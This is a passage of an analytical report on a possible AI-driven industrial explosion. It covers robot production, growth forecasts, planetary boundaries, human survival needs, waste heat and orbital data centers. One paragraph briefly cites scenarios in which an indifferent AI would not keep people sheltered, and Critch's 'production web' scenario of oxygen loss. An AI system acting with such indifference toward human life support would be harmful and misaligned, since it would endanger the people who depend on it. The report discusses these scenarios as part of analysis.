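| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The average doubling time is about three years. The number of humanoids is growing much faster, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want them for research or marketing because the robots can do little useful work. Denain and Rivière consider this growth rate a poor guide to the future.

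A robot that could do most manual jobs would create far more demand for robots, and wartime production gives some idea of how industry might respond. US fighter plane production was growing by 25% a year before the Second World War effort and then nearly tripled each year. Similar speed-ups would give established types of robots doubling times of 10 to 16 months. But the United States needed four years to build up a synthetic rubber industry, even with government money and wartime urgency. Wartime governments could also take workers and materials from the rest of the economy, which is not possible when all of industry has to grow at once.

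Building new factories adds an initial delay. Chinese companies can build one in six to nine months if cost is not a constraint, while Western companies usually need two years or more. Converting an existing car plant can take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

The scarcest parts in a humanoid robot are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Each robot needs 20 to 40. The world's entire supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the number made in 2025. Suppliers can expand, since reducers require far less precision than chips. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10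 million plausible.

These studies assume that people run the factories, and they mostly set aside the possibility that robots build robots. Their results therefore do not contradict a one-year doubling time after full automation, but they suggest that making enough robots for that kind of growth to begin could take several years.

### Would people and organizations set the pace?

Many economists expect much slower growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they expect AI's abilities to keep improving very quickly. Their baseline is 4% to 5% a year, which would double the economy in 14 to 18 years.

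Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulation. Similarly, Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, reports that executives describe teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI, but their companies as a whole have not made similar gains, and the teams cause conflict with other departments.

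This is good evidence that existing companies adapt slowly. It is weaker evidence about a new company that uses machines from the start, because such a company would have no departments to reorganize. It would still need land, permits and a grid connection, all of which people control.

Binder replies that a few remaining human tasks would not hold industry back for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold, a little over four doublings, before labor ran short again. This assumes the freed workers can learn the remaining task. Adding workers also cannot shorten a legally required wait.

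A simple formula shows how much waiting would matter. If equipment sits idle for an average of L years before it comes into use, the equipment that starts work today comes from an economy that was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). The growth rate is then

g = (Y/K) × e^(−gL).

Because g appears on both sides of the formula, a given delay reduces growth more when growth is fast. The table applies the formula to an economy that would double every year without the delay.

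| Average delay before equipment comes into use | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 1 year |
| 6 months | 1.3 years |
| 1 year | 1.6 years |
| 3 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 years | 4.6 years |

Even a ten-year delay would leave industry growing several times as fast as it does today, so slow procedures alone would not prevent an industrial explosion once machines could do all the work. To hold growth near its present pace, people would have to reserve essential tasks for themselves, consume nearly everything the machines produced, or limit how much anyone could build. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is stronger for the years before full automation, when companies still depend on human workers and managers.

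### Observations that would tell the forecasts apart

The clearest sign of an approaching industrial explosion would be a steep fall in the human labor needed to make a robot, counting everyone from the miner to the assembler. Halving that labor would let the same workforce make only twice as many robots, but if it fell by 99%, labor would hardly limit production. Falling robot prices are a less reliable sign, because a maker can also lower its prices by accepting less profit.

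Several other measurements would help.

| Measurement | If growth stays slow | If an industrial explosion is beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots made per year by the end of 2030 | 3 million or fewer | More than 10 million |
| Output of precision reducers by 2030 | About 4 times today's | 10 to 30 times today's |
| Share of US output that goes to investment | Near the present 18% | 40% to 50% or more |
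| Machinery and metal production | Grows by a few percent a year | Doubles in a year or less |
| Electricity production | Grows by a few percent a year | Doubles in about four years, then in about two |

The 2030 figures can distinguish the forecasts only if robots become able to do most manual work by about the end of 2027. If that happens later, low production in 2030 will show only that the technology was late. Kapoor and colleagues' view would gain much more support if companies still had not invested heavily in robots four or five years after robots became able to do most factory work.

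Electricity would be a late sign of an industrial explosion. In Binder's model it does not double in the first two years even if owners reinvest everything, so steady demand for power would not rule out an explosion that had already begun in machine and metal factories. How quickly the equipment and material needed to make each robot decline would help show whether growth could later accelerate from doubling every year to doubling every few weeks. If production doubled five times and each robot still took as much of both to make, the faster forecasts would look doubtful.

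GDP could overstate or understate industrial growth. Binder forecasts physical output instead, because goods that machines make in huge quantities would become very cheap and might add little to GDP.

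## How much industrial disruption can human life support tolerate?

Industry that doubled every two years would grow tenfold in less than seven. People could live alongside it only if the air, water, soil and climate they depend on could absorb the change. The best-known attempt to define how much change is safe is the planetary boundaries framework, which Johan Rockström and 28 colleagues proposed in *Nature* in 2009. Each boundary is a proposed limit on one human pressure on the Earth system, set to keep the planet near the stable state of the last 10,000 years, a period called the Holocene. Farming and cities began in the Holocene, and nobody knows how well a large civilization would do outside it.

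The framework covers nine processes: climate change, the loss of species and ecosystems, land clearing, changes to fresh water, nitrogen and phosphorus pollution, ocean acidification, airborne particles, damage to the ozone layer, and the release of synthetic substances such as plastics.

### How researchers set a boundary

For each process, researchers choose one or two measurable quantities, called control variables. They estimate how much each varied during the Holocene, then use models, records of past climates and expert judgment to find the range in which the risk of lasting damage rises. They set the boundary at the cautious end of that range and a "high-risk line" at the other. For carbon dioxide (CO₂), part of the original argument was that Earth had little permanent ice until the concentration fell to about 450 parts per million (ppm), give or take 100. The researchers therefore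 set the boundary at 350 ppm.

Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues (2025), in *Planetary Health Check 2025*, give these values for the processes that industry and farming affect most directly.

| Control variable | Boundary | High-risk line | Value in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO₂ in the air | 350 ppm | 450 ppm | 423 ppm |
| Extra heating from human activity, watts per square meter | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.97 |
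| Original forest still standing | 75% | 54% | 59% |
| Land with disturbed river flow | 12.9% | 50% | 22.6% |
| Land with disturbed soil moisture | 12.4% | 50% | 22.0% |
| Nitrogen fixed for farming, million tonnes a year | 62 | 82 | 165 |
| Mined phosphorus spread on cropland, million tonnes a year | 6.2 | 11.2 | 18.2 |

A newer edition, *Planetary Health Check 2026* (Caesar, Rockström et al., September 2026), reports that seven of the nine processes are beyond their boundaries, as in 2025. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) places climate, ecosystems, nitrogen and phosphorus, and synthetic substances in the high-risk zone. Land, fresh water and ocean acidity are between the boundary and the high-risk line. Only the ozone layer and airborne particles remain within limits.

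CO₂ has reached 426 ppm, but the assessment's figures can also change when its methods do. Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026), an interactive guide to the assessment, puts the remaining forest at 64%, five percentage points more than a year earlier. Forests did not regrow that much in a year, so a revised method is the likelier explanation, since each edition uses its own definitions. The ocean crossed its boundary in 2025 partly for the same reason. Researchers revised their estimate of the ocean's preindustrial chemistry, which raised the lower limit from 2.75 to 2.86 on the scale they use. The 2025 reading of 2.84 was below the new limit but above the old one.

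### What a boundary does not measure

A boundary marks a departure from Holocene conditions, not the point at which people die. Katherine Richardson, who led a 2023 update of the framework, compares exceeding one to having high blood pressure, which is "not a guarantee that you're going to have a heart attack" but raises the risk. Thompson (2026) reports in *9 'boundaries' keep Earth livable. We've breached 7 of them* that CO₂ passed the 350 ppm boundary in 1987. Since then, the world's population has grown from 5 billion to more than 8 billion, and average life expectancy has risen by about nine years.

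That record offers only limited reassurance, because some of the gains came from the same fertilizer and farmland that pushed nitrogen and land clearing past their boundaries, and because ice sheets take centuries to respond to warming. Still, it means that the number of boundaries exceeded is not a forecast of deaths.

The framework can also miss harm that kills people now. Its measure for airborne particles is the difference in haziness between the northern and southern hemispheres, chosen because an imbalance can shift the monsoons. If factories filled both hemispheres with equal amounts of smoke, the measure would show no problem. South Asia's air already exceeds a separate regional limit. The framework has no boundary for the heat that industry releases directly, which is negligible today.

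### Critics and replies

In 2012 Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, argued that several of the processes have no global threshold. Draining a river in one basin does not push rivers on other continents toward collapse. Whether clearing a forest does more harm than good depends on the place and on what people gain from it, so a single global limit could be a poor guide for managing land or water.

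Rockström and colleagues replied that they had never claimed a global tipping point for every process. Some pressures matter because local damage adds up and weakens the planet's ability to absorb other shocks. Their 2015 revision added regional limits for several processes, and later work set limits place by place. Altiorem's *60 percent of the world's land area is in a precarious state* describes a model in which ecosystems on 60% of land have changed more than they can safely tolerate, with 38% at high risk. In 1900 the figures were 37% and 14%.

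In a sharper criticism in 2018, José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm said they saw no evidence for a safe limit on species loss and feared that publishing one would encourage people to destroy nature up to that limit. Rockström's group answered that a boundary is set well before any suspected threshold and is not permission to use up the remaining space.

The limits also depend on value judgments. Scientists can estimate how risk rises with CO₂, but they cannot determine scientifically how much risk is acceptable or whether the Holocene is the right standard. The 2009 paper acknowledged this. One example is the tenth boundary, for ice, snow and frozen ground, that researchers proposed in *Science* in November 2026. According to Globaïa's *Planetary Boundaries*, they set it at the edge of the Holocene range, usually the lowest 5% of past values, and call it precautionary and provisional.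 A society willing to adapt to less snow could reasonably set it elsewhere.

The criticism about thresholds matters most for side-effect displacement. If many limits are regional, industry could make one region after another unlivable without the whole planet failing at once. Global Challenges Foundation's *Ecological Collapse* (2026) recounts how the Aral Sea, once the world's fourth-largest lake, shrank by 90% after engineers diverted its rivers for irrigation. People around it lost their fishing and their health, while the rest of the world barely noticed.

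### What people strictly need

Oxygen depletion is the least pressing problem. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning all the coal, oil and gas that geologists think exists would use up only a few percent of it. The loss of breathable oxygen in Critch's production web scenario would therefore require something much larger than burning fuel. Air pollution is a more immediate danger. The World Health Organization attributes about 4 million early deaths a year to outdoor air pollution.

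Heat has a firmer limit, because sweating only cools people if the sweat evaporates. The wet-bulb temperature, measured with a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, combines temperature and humidity. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber argued in 2010 that nobody could survive many hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, even resting in the shade with a fan. Later experiments at Pennsylvania State University found that healthy young adults doing light activity in humid air began to overheat at about 31°C. Sherwood and Huber estimated that global warming of about 7°C would push some regions past 35°C, and that warming of 11 to 12°C would do the same to the regions where most people now live. Crop failures and deaths among the old and the sick would begin with much less warming.

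People drink about 3 liters of water a day and need around 50 in total, including cooking and washing. Growing one person's food takes roughly 3,000 liters a day, most of it rain. Desalinating a cubic meter of seawater takes about 3 kilowatt-hours, so supplying the 50 liters would take an average of 6 watts per person. Supplying the 3,000 liters for food would take about 375 watts, a sixth of current energy use per person. Supplying water is therefore partly an energy problem, at least for people who live near a coast and can pay for the energy.

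Farming occupies about a third of the world's land, most of it pasture. Bare survival would take much less. A person could get enough calories from 250 kg of wheat a year, which takes a fourteenth of a hectare to grow, so 8 billion people would need about 570 million hectares, or 4% of the land. They would have a poor diet and no reserve against a bad harvest. The gap between 4% and a third is one reason estimates of how much land people need differ so widely.

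### Multiplying today's industry

A simple test is to multiply today's industry by 2, 4 and 10 while keeping its methods the same. The starting figures are rounded. The last two rows assume that the higher emissions begin immediately and then stay constant.

| | Today | ×2 | ×4 | ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, billion tonnes a year | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 19 |
| Cement, billion tonnes a year | 4 | 8 | 16 | 40 |
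| Metal ore, billion tonnes a year | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 or more |
| Land under towns, roads and mines, million km² | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 16 |
| CO₂ emissions, billion tonnes a year | 42 | 84 | 168 | 420 |
| Time until CO₂ reaches 450 ppm | 8 years | 4 years | 2 years | 10 months |
| Time until warming reaches 4°C | 140 years | 70 years | 35 years | 14 years |

The ppm row uses the rise of 3 ppm between the 2025 and 2026 assessments. The warming row starts from about 1.4°C and uses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate of 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO₂. Both CO₂ and temperature could rise faster than these rows show. Land and oceans have absorbed more than half of human emissions, and We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026) reports that the scientists behind the latest assessment question whether models overestimate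 how much CO₂ the land will keep absorbing.

As industry expands, a stable climate is the first part of human life support to fail. At twice today's emissions, people would have decades to adapt, though many would suffer. At ten times today's emissions, the world would warm by almost 0.2°C a year and could pass 7°C of warming in about 30 years. Steel and cement production alone, at ten times today's output, would emit about 60 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year, more than the whole world emits now.

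However, the warning would come late. If emissions doubled every two years until they were ten times as high, they would add only about half a degree of warming during that time. A government that waited for visible damage would by then face an industry ten times as large, and most of the warming would still be to come.

Local air and water would fail at about the same time as the climate, and sooner in places with many factories. More smoke would kill more people wherever it collected. Climate change is also the main cause of disruption to rivers and soils, so high emissions would reduce water supplies even where no factory used the water.

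Land lasts longer, since built-up land would have to grow to ten times its present extent to cover as much ground as all the world's cropland does now, though builders often prefer the flat, well-watered land that farmers also want. Forests could reach their high-risk line sooner. If today's forests cover 40 million square kilometers, the gap between the 59% of forest that remains and the high-risk line at 54% is about 3.4 million square kilometers, slightly more than the area of India. A tenfold expansion of built-up land would cross that line if a quarter of the new construction replaced forest, while a fourfold expansion would cross it only if about 70% did. If 64% of forest remains, as the newer figure has it, about twice as much could be lost before reaching the line.

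An industrial explosion need not increase farming, because machines don't need food. Farmland couldn't grow fourfold anyway, since that would take more land than exists. Crops and livestock cause nearly 90% of recent forest loss, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Land-system change*, and fertilizer causes most of the excess nitrogen. Forest loss and excess nitrogen would therefore increase mainly if people became richer and ate more meat, or if industry burned crops as fuel.

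### Mining

Growth in mining is harder to estimate because miners tend to use the richest ore first, so later ore contains less metal. At today's grades, a tonne of copper requires at least 200 tonnes of ore, so the world's 23 million tonnes of copper a year require about 4.6 billion tonnes of ore. Binder considers a 33-fold increase possible in an economy ten times larger. That would bring copper ore alone to about 150 billion tonnes a year, more than the 107 billion tonnes of ore, sand, fuel, crops and wood that people now take from the Earth each year.

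Almost all of that ore would end up as tailings, the finely ground waste left after mills extract the metal. Companies usually pump this waste as slurry into ponds behind dams. A year's tailings from 150 billion tonnes of ore would fill about 100 cubic kilometers, enough to cover an area larger than Greater London to a depth of 50 meters. The dams can burst. One collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil in 2019 and killed about 270 people. Metals and acid can also seep into groundwater for decades after a mine closes.

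The larger copper industry would use about 75 cubic kilometers of fresh water a year, at a typical rate of half a cubic meter per tonne of ore. That is about 2% of what people now withdraw worldwide, but many of the largest copper deposits lie in Chile's Atacama Desert, where there is hardly any water to spare. Some mines there already use seawater.

Mines cover about 100,000 square kilometers worldwide, so a tenfold increase would leave them on less than 1% of Earth's land. But their roads and towns spread the damage beyond the mines themselves. Laura Sonter and colleagues found in 2017 that mining in the Brazilian Amazon increased forest loss up to 70 kilometers from the boundaries of mining leases.

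Recycling could replace little mining while industry was doubling quickly, because scrap comes from products made years earlier, when output was smaller. If output doubled every two years and products lasted 20, scrap could meet only about a thousandth of current demand.

### Which failures cleaner methods would remove

Solar and nuclear power would prevent most of the CO₂ emissions, and filters can catch most smoke. Steelmakers can use hydrogen instead of coal. Cement is harder, because more than half of its emissions come from the limestone, which releases CO₂ when kilns turn it into lime. Forty billion tonnes of cement a year would release about 15 billion tonnes of CO₂ this way, over a third of today's total emissions, even if every kiln ran on clean electricity. Producers would have to capture that CO₂ or make cement from something else.

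Mining companies can press the water out of tailings and stack them dry, which saves water and makes a dam collapse like the one at Brumadinho much less likely. They would still have to dig the ore and store the waste. Clean methods also don't reduce the land that mines and factories cover, and solar panels and batteries also need metals.

Methods that cut pollution could therefore turn the tenfold case from a planetary disaster into a severe but mostly regional problem of land, water and waste. Companies might not adopt them, however, because industry could grow faster by burning fossil fuels.

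### Supplied settlements or a livable planet

People already live in places that could not support them without engineering. Cities on the Persian Gulf rely on desalination and air conditioning to provide water and tolerable temperatures for tens of millions of people. But they import most of their food from farms in places that still have rain, soil and a bearable climate.

Sealed settlements would have to replace those too. In Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of 1.27 hectares in Arizona, eight people tried from 1991 to 1993 to live on what they grew. Within 16 months, microbes in the rich soil had reduced the oxygen in the air from 21% to about 14%, and the managers had to pump more in. Concrete had absorbed the CO₂ that would have revealed the problem. A Chinese trial in 2017 and 2018, Lunar Palace 1, did better. Crews of four took turns living there for a total of 370 days and recycled about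 98% of their materials, though the system ran on outside power.

Energy would be the main obstacle to feeding everyone with crops grown under lamps. If lamps turn half their electricity into light and crops store 2% of that light as edible calories, feeding one person takes about 10,000 watts. Feeding 8 billion would take four times as much energy as humanity now uses. An industry ten times today's size would need 40% of its energy for this, while one a thousand times larger would need less than half a percent. An expanding industry could therefore ruin outdoor farming years before it could easily spare the energy to replace it.

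The four views disagree about whether such settlements would be good enough. Greenblatt's estimates count people in shelters as survivors, while Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an indifferent AI would provide even shelters. The competition and institutional arguments mostly concern the open planet, where people can grow food, move away or refuse a supplier's terms. Residents of a sealed settlement depend on whoever runs its machines, so they could have lost their habitat even if they are well fed.

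So far, the evidence for replacing natural life support comes from groups smaller than a school class. A convincing test would need thousands of people, including infants and the elderly, to live for a decade or more with no food, water or air from outside. They would have to make their own spare parts and recover from a failed harvest or a broken recycling plant without rescue. Several independent settlements would have to succeed, since one could succeed by luck. To show that such settlements could protect ordinary people, the builders would also have to bring the cost down to what the poorest could afford or someone else would reliably pay.

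## When would waste heat make Earth too hot?

Even an industry that ran entirely on clean power would release waste heat in proportion to the energy it used. If its energy use on Earth kept doubling, the waste heat would eventually make the planet too hot.

### Why used energy ends as heat

A typical coal or nuclear plant turns 33% to 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity and releases the rest as heat. Better engineering can raise that share, but an engine that works between a hot temperature T₁ and a cold temperature T₂, both in kelvins, can turn at most 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat into work. With steam at 873 K (600°C) and river water at 293 K (20°C), the limit is 66%.

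The electricity soon becomes heat too. Servers store none of this energy in their results, so they warm a room as much as an electric heater drawing the same power. A train's energy ends up as heat in its brakes and in the air it pushes aside. A little energy escapes to space as light or radio waves, and some stays in refined metals for years. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) therefore treats waste heat as roughly equal to energy use. More efficient servers do more computing per joule but still turn each joule into heat.

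### Which power sources add heat

Using coal, gas, uranium or fusion fuel adds heat to the planet by releasing energy that would otherwise stay stored. Satellites that beamed solar power down would also add heat, because most of the sunlight they collected would have missed Earth. Wind turbines and hydroelectric dams add almost none. They use energy that the Sun has already delivered, and friction in the air and rivers would have turned it into heat anyway.

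Solar panels on the ground add heat mainly because they reflect less sunlight than the surface they cover. If the surface reflects a fraction a of the light, and the panel reflects b and turns e into electricity, each joule of electricity adds (a − b)/e joules of heat. The table is for panels that reflect 5% of the light and turn 20% into electricity.

| Source of electricity | Heat added per joule of electricity |
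|---|---|
| Coal or nuclear plant | 2.5 to 3 joules |
| Solar power beamed from space | Slightly more than 1 joule |
| Panels on pale desert that reflects 35% | 1.5 joules |
| Panels on grassland that reflects 20% | 0.75 joules |
| Panels on dark sea that reflects 6% | Almost none |
| Wind and hydroelectric power | Almost none |

Balbi and Lingam calculate that solar power could add as little as 0.3 joules of heat per joule of usable energy, but only with an ideal panel that turns all the light it absorbs into usable energy. In deserts, where solar plants would compete least with farms, real panels would add about half as much heat as a nuclear plant.

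Solar power on the ground also has an upper limit. If perfectly black panels covered the whole planet, Earth would absorb the 30% of sunlight it now reflects. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, the surface would be about 27°C warmer.

### How much warming the heat would cause

Human energy use of 2×10¹³ W, spread over Earth's 5.1×10¹⁴ square meters, comes to 0.04 W per square meter. Earth absorbs about 240 W of sunlight per square meter and, at a steady temperature, radiates the same amount back to space. If industry adds heat, the planet warms until it radiates that heat away as well.

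The heat an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a 0.25% rise in temperature is enough to radiate 1% more heat. Earth radiates to space like an object at 255 K. Extra heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight, or 2.4 W per square meter, would therefore warm Earth by about 0.6°C.

This simple balance leaves out climate feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapor, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that doubling the CO₂ in the air traps about 3.9 W per square meter and eventually warms the planet by about 3°C, or 0.77°C for each watt per square meter. At that rate, 2.4 W per square meter would cause nearly 2°C of warming.

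| Source of extra heating | Watts per square meter | Warming by simple balance | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers using 1,000 TWh a year | 0.0002 | 0.00006°C | 0.0002°C |
| All human energy use today | 0.04 | 0.01°C | 0.03°C |
| Waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight | 2.4 | 0.6°C | 2°C |
| A doubling of CO₂ | 3.9 | 1°C | 3°C |
| Waste heat equal to 10% of absorbed sunlight | 24 | 6°C | 18°C |

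The 18°C figure is rough because feedbacks could become stronger or weaker so far from present conditions. If they stayed the same, warming from waste heat would reach 11 to 12°C between the eighth and ninth doublings of today's energy use. Sherwood and Huber estimate that this much warming would make the regions where most people live too hot and humid to survive in.

Unlike CO₂, which stays in the air for centuries, waste heat stops when the machines stop. It also matters much less than CO₂ as long as industry burns fossil fuels. Ten times today's energy use would release 0.4 W per square meter and eventually cause about 0.3°C of warming, while ten times today's CO₂ emissions would cause that much warming in less than two years. Waste heat therefore becomes the main limit only once industry has stopped emitting CO₂.

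### Balbi and Lingam's thousand years

Balbi and Lingam ask how long a planet could support a civilization whose energy use kept growing. They consider two warming thresholds. A rapid rise of about 6°C might cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and a rise of about 42°C would cause a "moist greenhouse", in which a planet can lose much of its water. They conclude that energy growth of about 1% a year would end habitable conditions within about 1,000 years.

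They count from the start of exponential growth, around 1800 on Earth, but the conclusion also holds from today. At 1% growth a year from the present level, their formula gives 6°C of warming after about 620 years and 42°C after about 850. The formula leaves out feedbacks, so the real times would probably be shorter. When they compared it with climate simulations of waste heat in the United States and western Europe in 2100, the formula gave 0.36°C and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C.

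The timing depends little on how much heat each machine releases. If engineers somehow cut waste heat by 90%, energy use could grow tenfold before the heat returned to its earlier level. At 1% annual growth, this would take about 230 years, but an industry that doubled every year would take just over three.

Balbi and Lingam mention that a civilization could escape the limit by no longer increasing its energy use, moving industry into space, or reflecting more sunlight with particles in the air or shades in orbit. Reflecting sunlight could offset a small amount of waste heat, but offsetting 24 W per square meter would require reflecting a tenth of the sunlight Earth now absorbs. Crops and solar panels would get less light, and people would have to maintain the shades for as long as the machines ran.

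### A timetable of doublings

Human energy use is now 2×10¹³ W. It would reach 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs after about 6 doublings, 10% after 9, and the Sun's whole output after 44. The table shows how long this would take if all human energy use doubled at a steady rate.

| Energy use reaches | Doubling every 30 years | Every 2 years | Every year | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of absorbed sunlight | 180 years | 12 years | 6 years | 6 months |
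| 10% of absorbed sunlight | 270 years | 18 years | 9 years | 9 months |
| The Sun's whole output | 1,320 years | 88 years | 44 years | 3 years and 8 months |

A doubling time of 30 years is close to the recent pace. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) reports that energy use grew by an average of 2.1% a year from 1964 to 2024, which doubles it in 33 years. The one- and two-year columns match Binder's estimates for a fully automated economy, and the one-month column is closer to Forethought's speculation about robots that copy themselves very quickly. Only an industry in space could reach the last row.

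The fast columns start too early, because rapid growth would begin in a small group of robot factories, mines and power plants rather than across today's whole economy. If that group used a thousandth of humanity's energy at first, it would need 10 doublings to match present use and about 6 more to reach 1% of absorbed sunlight. With a doubling time of one year, that would take 16 years instead of 6. For most of the first decade, the group would add little to the world's total energy use.

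Nachtrieb, of MIT, and Smith, of the rocket company Blue Origin, calculate that waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in about 1,000 years if energy use grows by 1% a year, but in only 67 years if it grows by 15%, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use. The 67-year figure depends heavily on its starting point, because it applies that rate to all human energy use, while AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 by their estimate. If data centers alone grew that fast, they would take about 39 years to match humanity's present energy use, and the surface would reach the boiling point after about 106 years.

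Fuel would not necessarily run out before this growth made Earth too hot. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium in the oceans, which fusion plants could burn, holds more than 20 million times as much energy as all the coal, oil, gas and uranium that people could still extract. But nobody has built a commercial fusion plant, and growth of 15% a year rarely lasts a century.

### Is AI's heat already close to a planetary limit?

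Two papers argue that heat from AI is a pressing danger. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, propose that ecosystems would collapse if civilization released heat faster than some maximum rate. They give no value for that rate, so nobody can use their argument to calculate when this would happen. They also call solar power thermally safe, overlooking that solar panels absorb sunlight that pale ground would have reflected.

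In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) propose AI's heat as a tenth planetary boundary and warn that people have less than 6.5 years before warming passes a critical threshold. Their calculation has three steps.

1. They assume that 0.3°C of warming remains before the world reaches 1.5°C. At 4.76×10²³ joules per degree, this would take 1.42×10²³ joules.
2. Earth now absorbs 1.36 W per square meter more than it radiates, so it gains 2.19×10²² joules a year.
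3. Dividing the first amount by the second gives 6.5 years.

This calculation does not include AI's heat. The 1.36 W is the whole planet's energy imbalance, which exists mainly because greenhouse gases trap heat from the Sun. Data centers using 1,000 TWh a year would release about 0.0002 W per square meter, or a six-thousandth of the imbalance. Including their heat would shorten the 6.5 years by about nine hours. Zhu and Zhu call AI's heat "currently a minor factor". The CO₂ from data centers' power plants contributes more to warming than the heat they release.

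They also suggest that uncontrolled AI growth could cut the 6.5 years to four or five. For heat alone to do that, AI would have to release, on average, 10 to 20 times as much heat as all human energy use does today. Data centers would have to average about 4,000 to 8,000 times their 2025 power use over those few years. Even an industry that doubled every year could not grow that fast.

The figure is not a good climate forecast either. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026), published in Earth System Science Data, puts human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025. That leaves 0.13°C before warming reaches 1.5°C, not the 0.3°C used in the calculation, and the study projects that warming will pass 1.5°C in about four years. The calculation also implies warming of 0.46°C a decade, while the study found 0.27°C. The world could therefore reach 1.5°C sooner than Zhu and Zhu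 say, but greenhouse gases would be the cause. Governments chose 1.5°C as a goal in the Paris Agreement. It is not a known threshold for ecosystem collapse, and the risks increase both below and above it.

Zhu and Zhu's figure for the heat needed to warm the planet is more useful for showing that warming from waste heat would lag behind an industrial explosion, as warming from CO₂ would. Suppose waste heat doubled every year until it equaled 10% of absorbed sunlight. Even if none of the added heat escaped, the world would have warmed by only about 1.2°C by then, because the oceans take so long to heat up. But it would be warming by about 0.8°C a year, and if waste heat stayed at that level, most of the eventual 18°C would still be to come. Land would warm sooner than the oceans.

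### Heat around data centers

A data center can warm its neighborhood even though its effect on the planet is tiny. Researchers at Arizona State University drove cars with temperature sensors around four data centers near Phoenix in 2025. The university's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports that the air downwind was 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer on average than the air upwind, and at most 2.2°C warmer. The researchers could detect the difference up to about 500 meters away. In a hot city this is harmful because people run their air conditioners more, which releases still more heat outdoors.

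Claims of much wider warming have weaker support. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' et al., 2026) used satellite measurements to estimate that the land around AI data centers becomes 2°C warmer on average after they open, which could affect more than 340 million people. Masley replied in a blog post that satellites also measure the new buildings and parking lots, which can be much hotter than the grass they replaced. By Masley's calculation, heat from the servers could explain only 1% to 3% of the warming, but Masley could not explain why temperatures jumped when the data centers opened instead of during construction.

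A later study followed 12 data centers near Tokyo through 13 years of satellite images. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) reports that the ground became about 2°C cooler by day after the centers opened, because their roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they replaced. At night, when heat from the servers should be easiest to detect, the ground around clusters of data centers warmed by less than 0.3°C. The study calculated that the warming claimed earlier would require 6 to 43 times as much heat as the data centers can release. Its lead author works for a development corporation, but the Phoenix measurements also suggest that the heat stays close to the site.

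## Would building in space relieve Earth or darken it?

Industry in space could shed its waste heat without warming Earth. Machines there cool themselves by radiating infrared, so a company that added machines could add radiators too, whereas all industry on Earth shares one surface that radiates heat to space. Industry in space would also have far more energy and material to use. The Sun gives off about 3 billion times as much power as Earth absorbs, and the planet Mercury contains about 3 billion times as much material as people take from Earth in a year.

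The lowest orbits have less of this advantage. Earth fills between a quarter and a third of the sky around a satellite 500 to 1,000 km up. If the satellite radiated evenly in all directions, that share of its heat would still reach Earth.

### Orbital data centers in 2026

Computing would be the easiest industry to move, and companies already have plans for it. On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved SpaceX's plan to put a million data-center satellites, called Starmind, into low orbit. Marcia Smith reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) that the company must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of them by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040.

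Each satellite would measure 70 to 75 meters, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Even if each were a solid square 75 meters wide, the full million would cover only about one part in 23,000 of Earth's disk, too little to noticeably dim the Sun. They could change the night sky much more. According to *Rings in the Sky* (2026), orbital data centers could become some of its most prominent structures.

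Other projects are smaller or at an earlier stage. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) describes Google's Project Suncatcher, which would fly the company's AI chips in tight clusters of satellites, and a Chinese constellation whose 12 satellites have run a language model in orbit. Forethought estimates that a solar panel in an orbit with nearly constant sunlight produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth. Cooling also looks manageable, because light carbon-fiber radiators might shed about 175 watts per kilogram, compared with 13 for those on the International Space Station, though nobody has flown them at the necessary scale.

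The price of launches matters most. It is about $1,500 per kilogram today.

| Data center using 1 gigawatt | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| On Earth, with power from the grid | $37.6 billion |
| On Earth, with its own solar and gas power | $36.8 billion |
| In orbit, at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| In orbit, at $100 per kilogram, with lighter servers | $35.0 billion |
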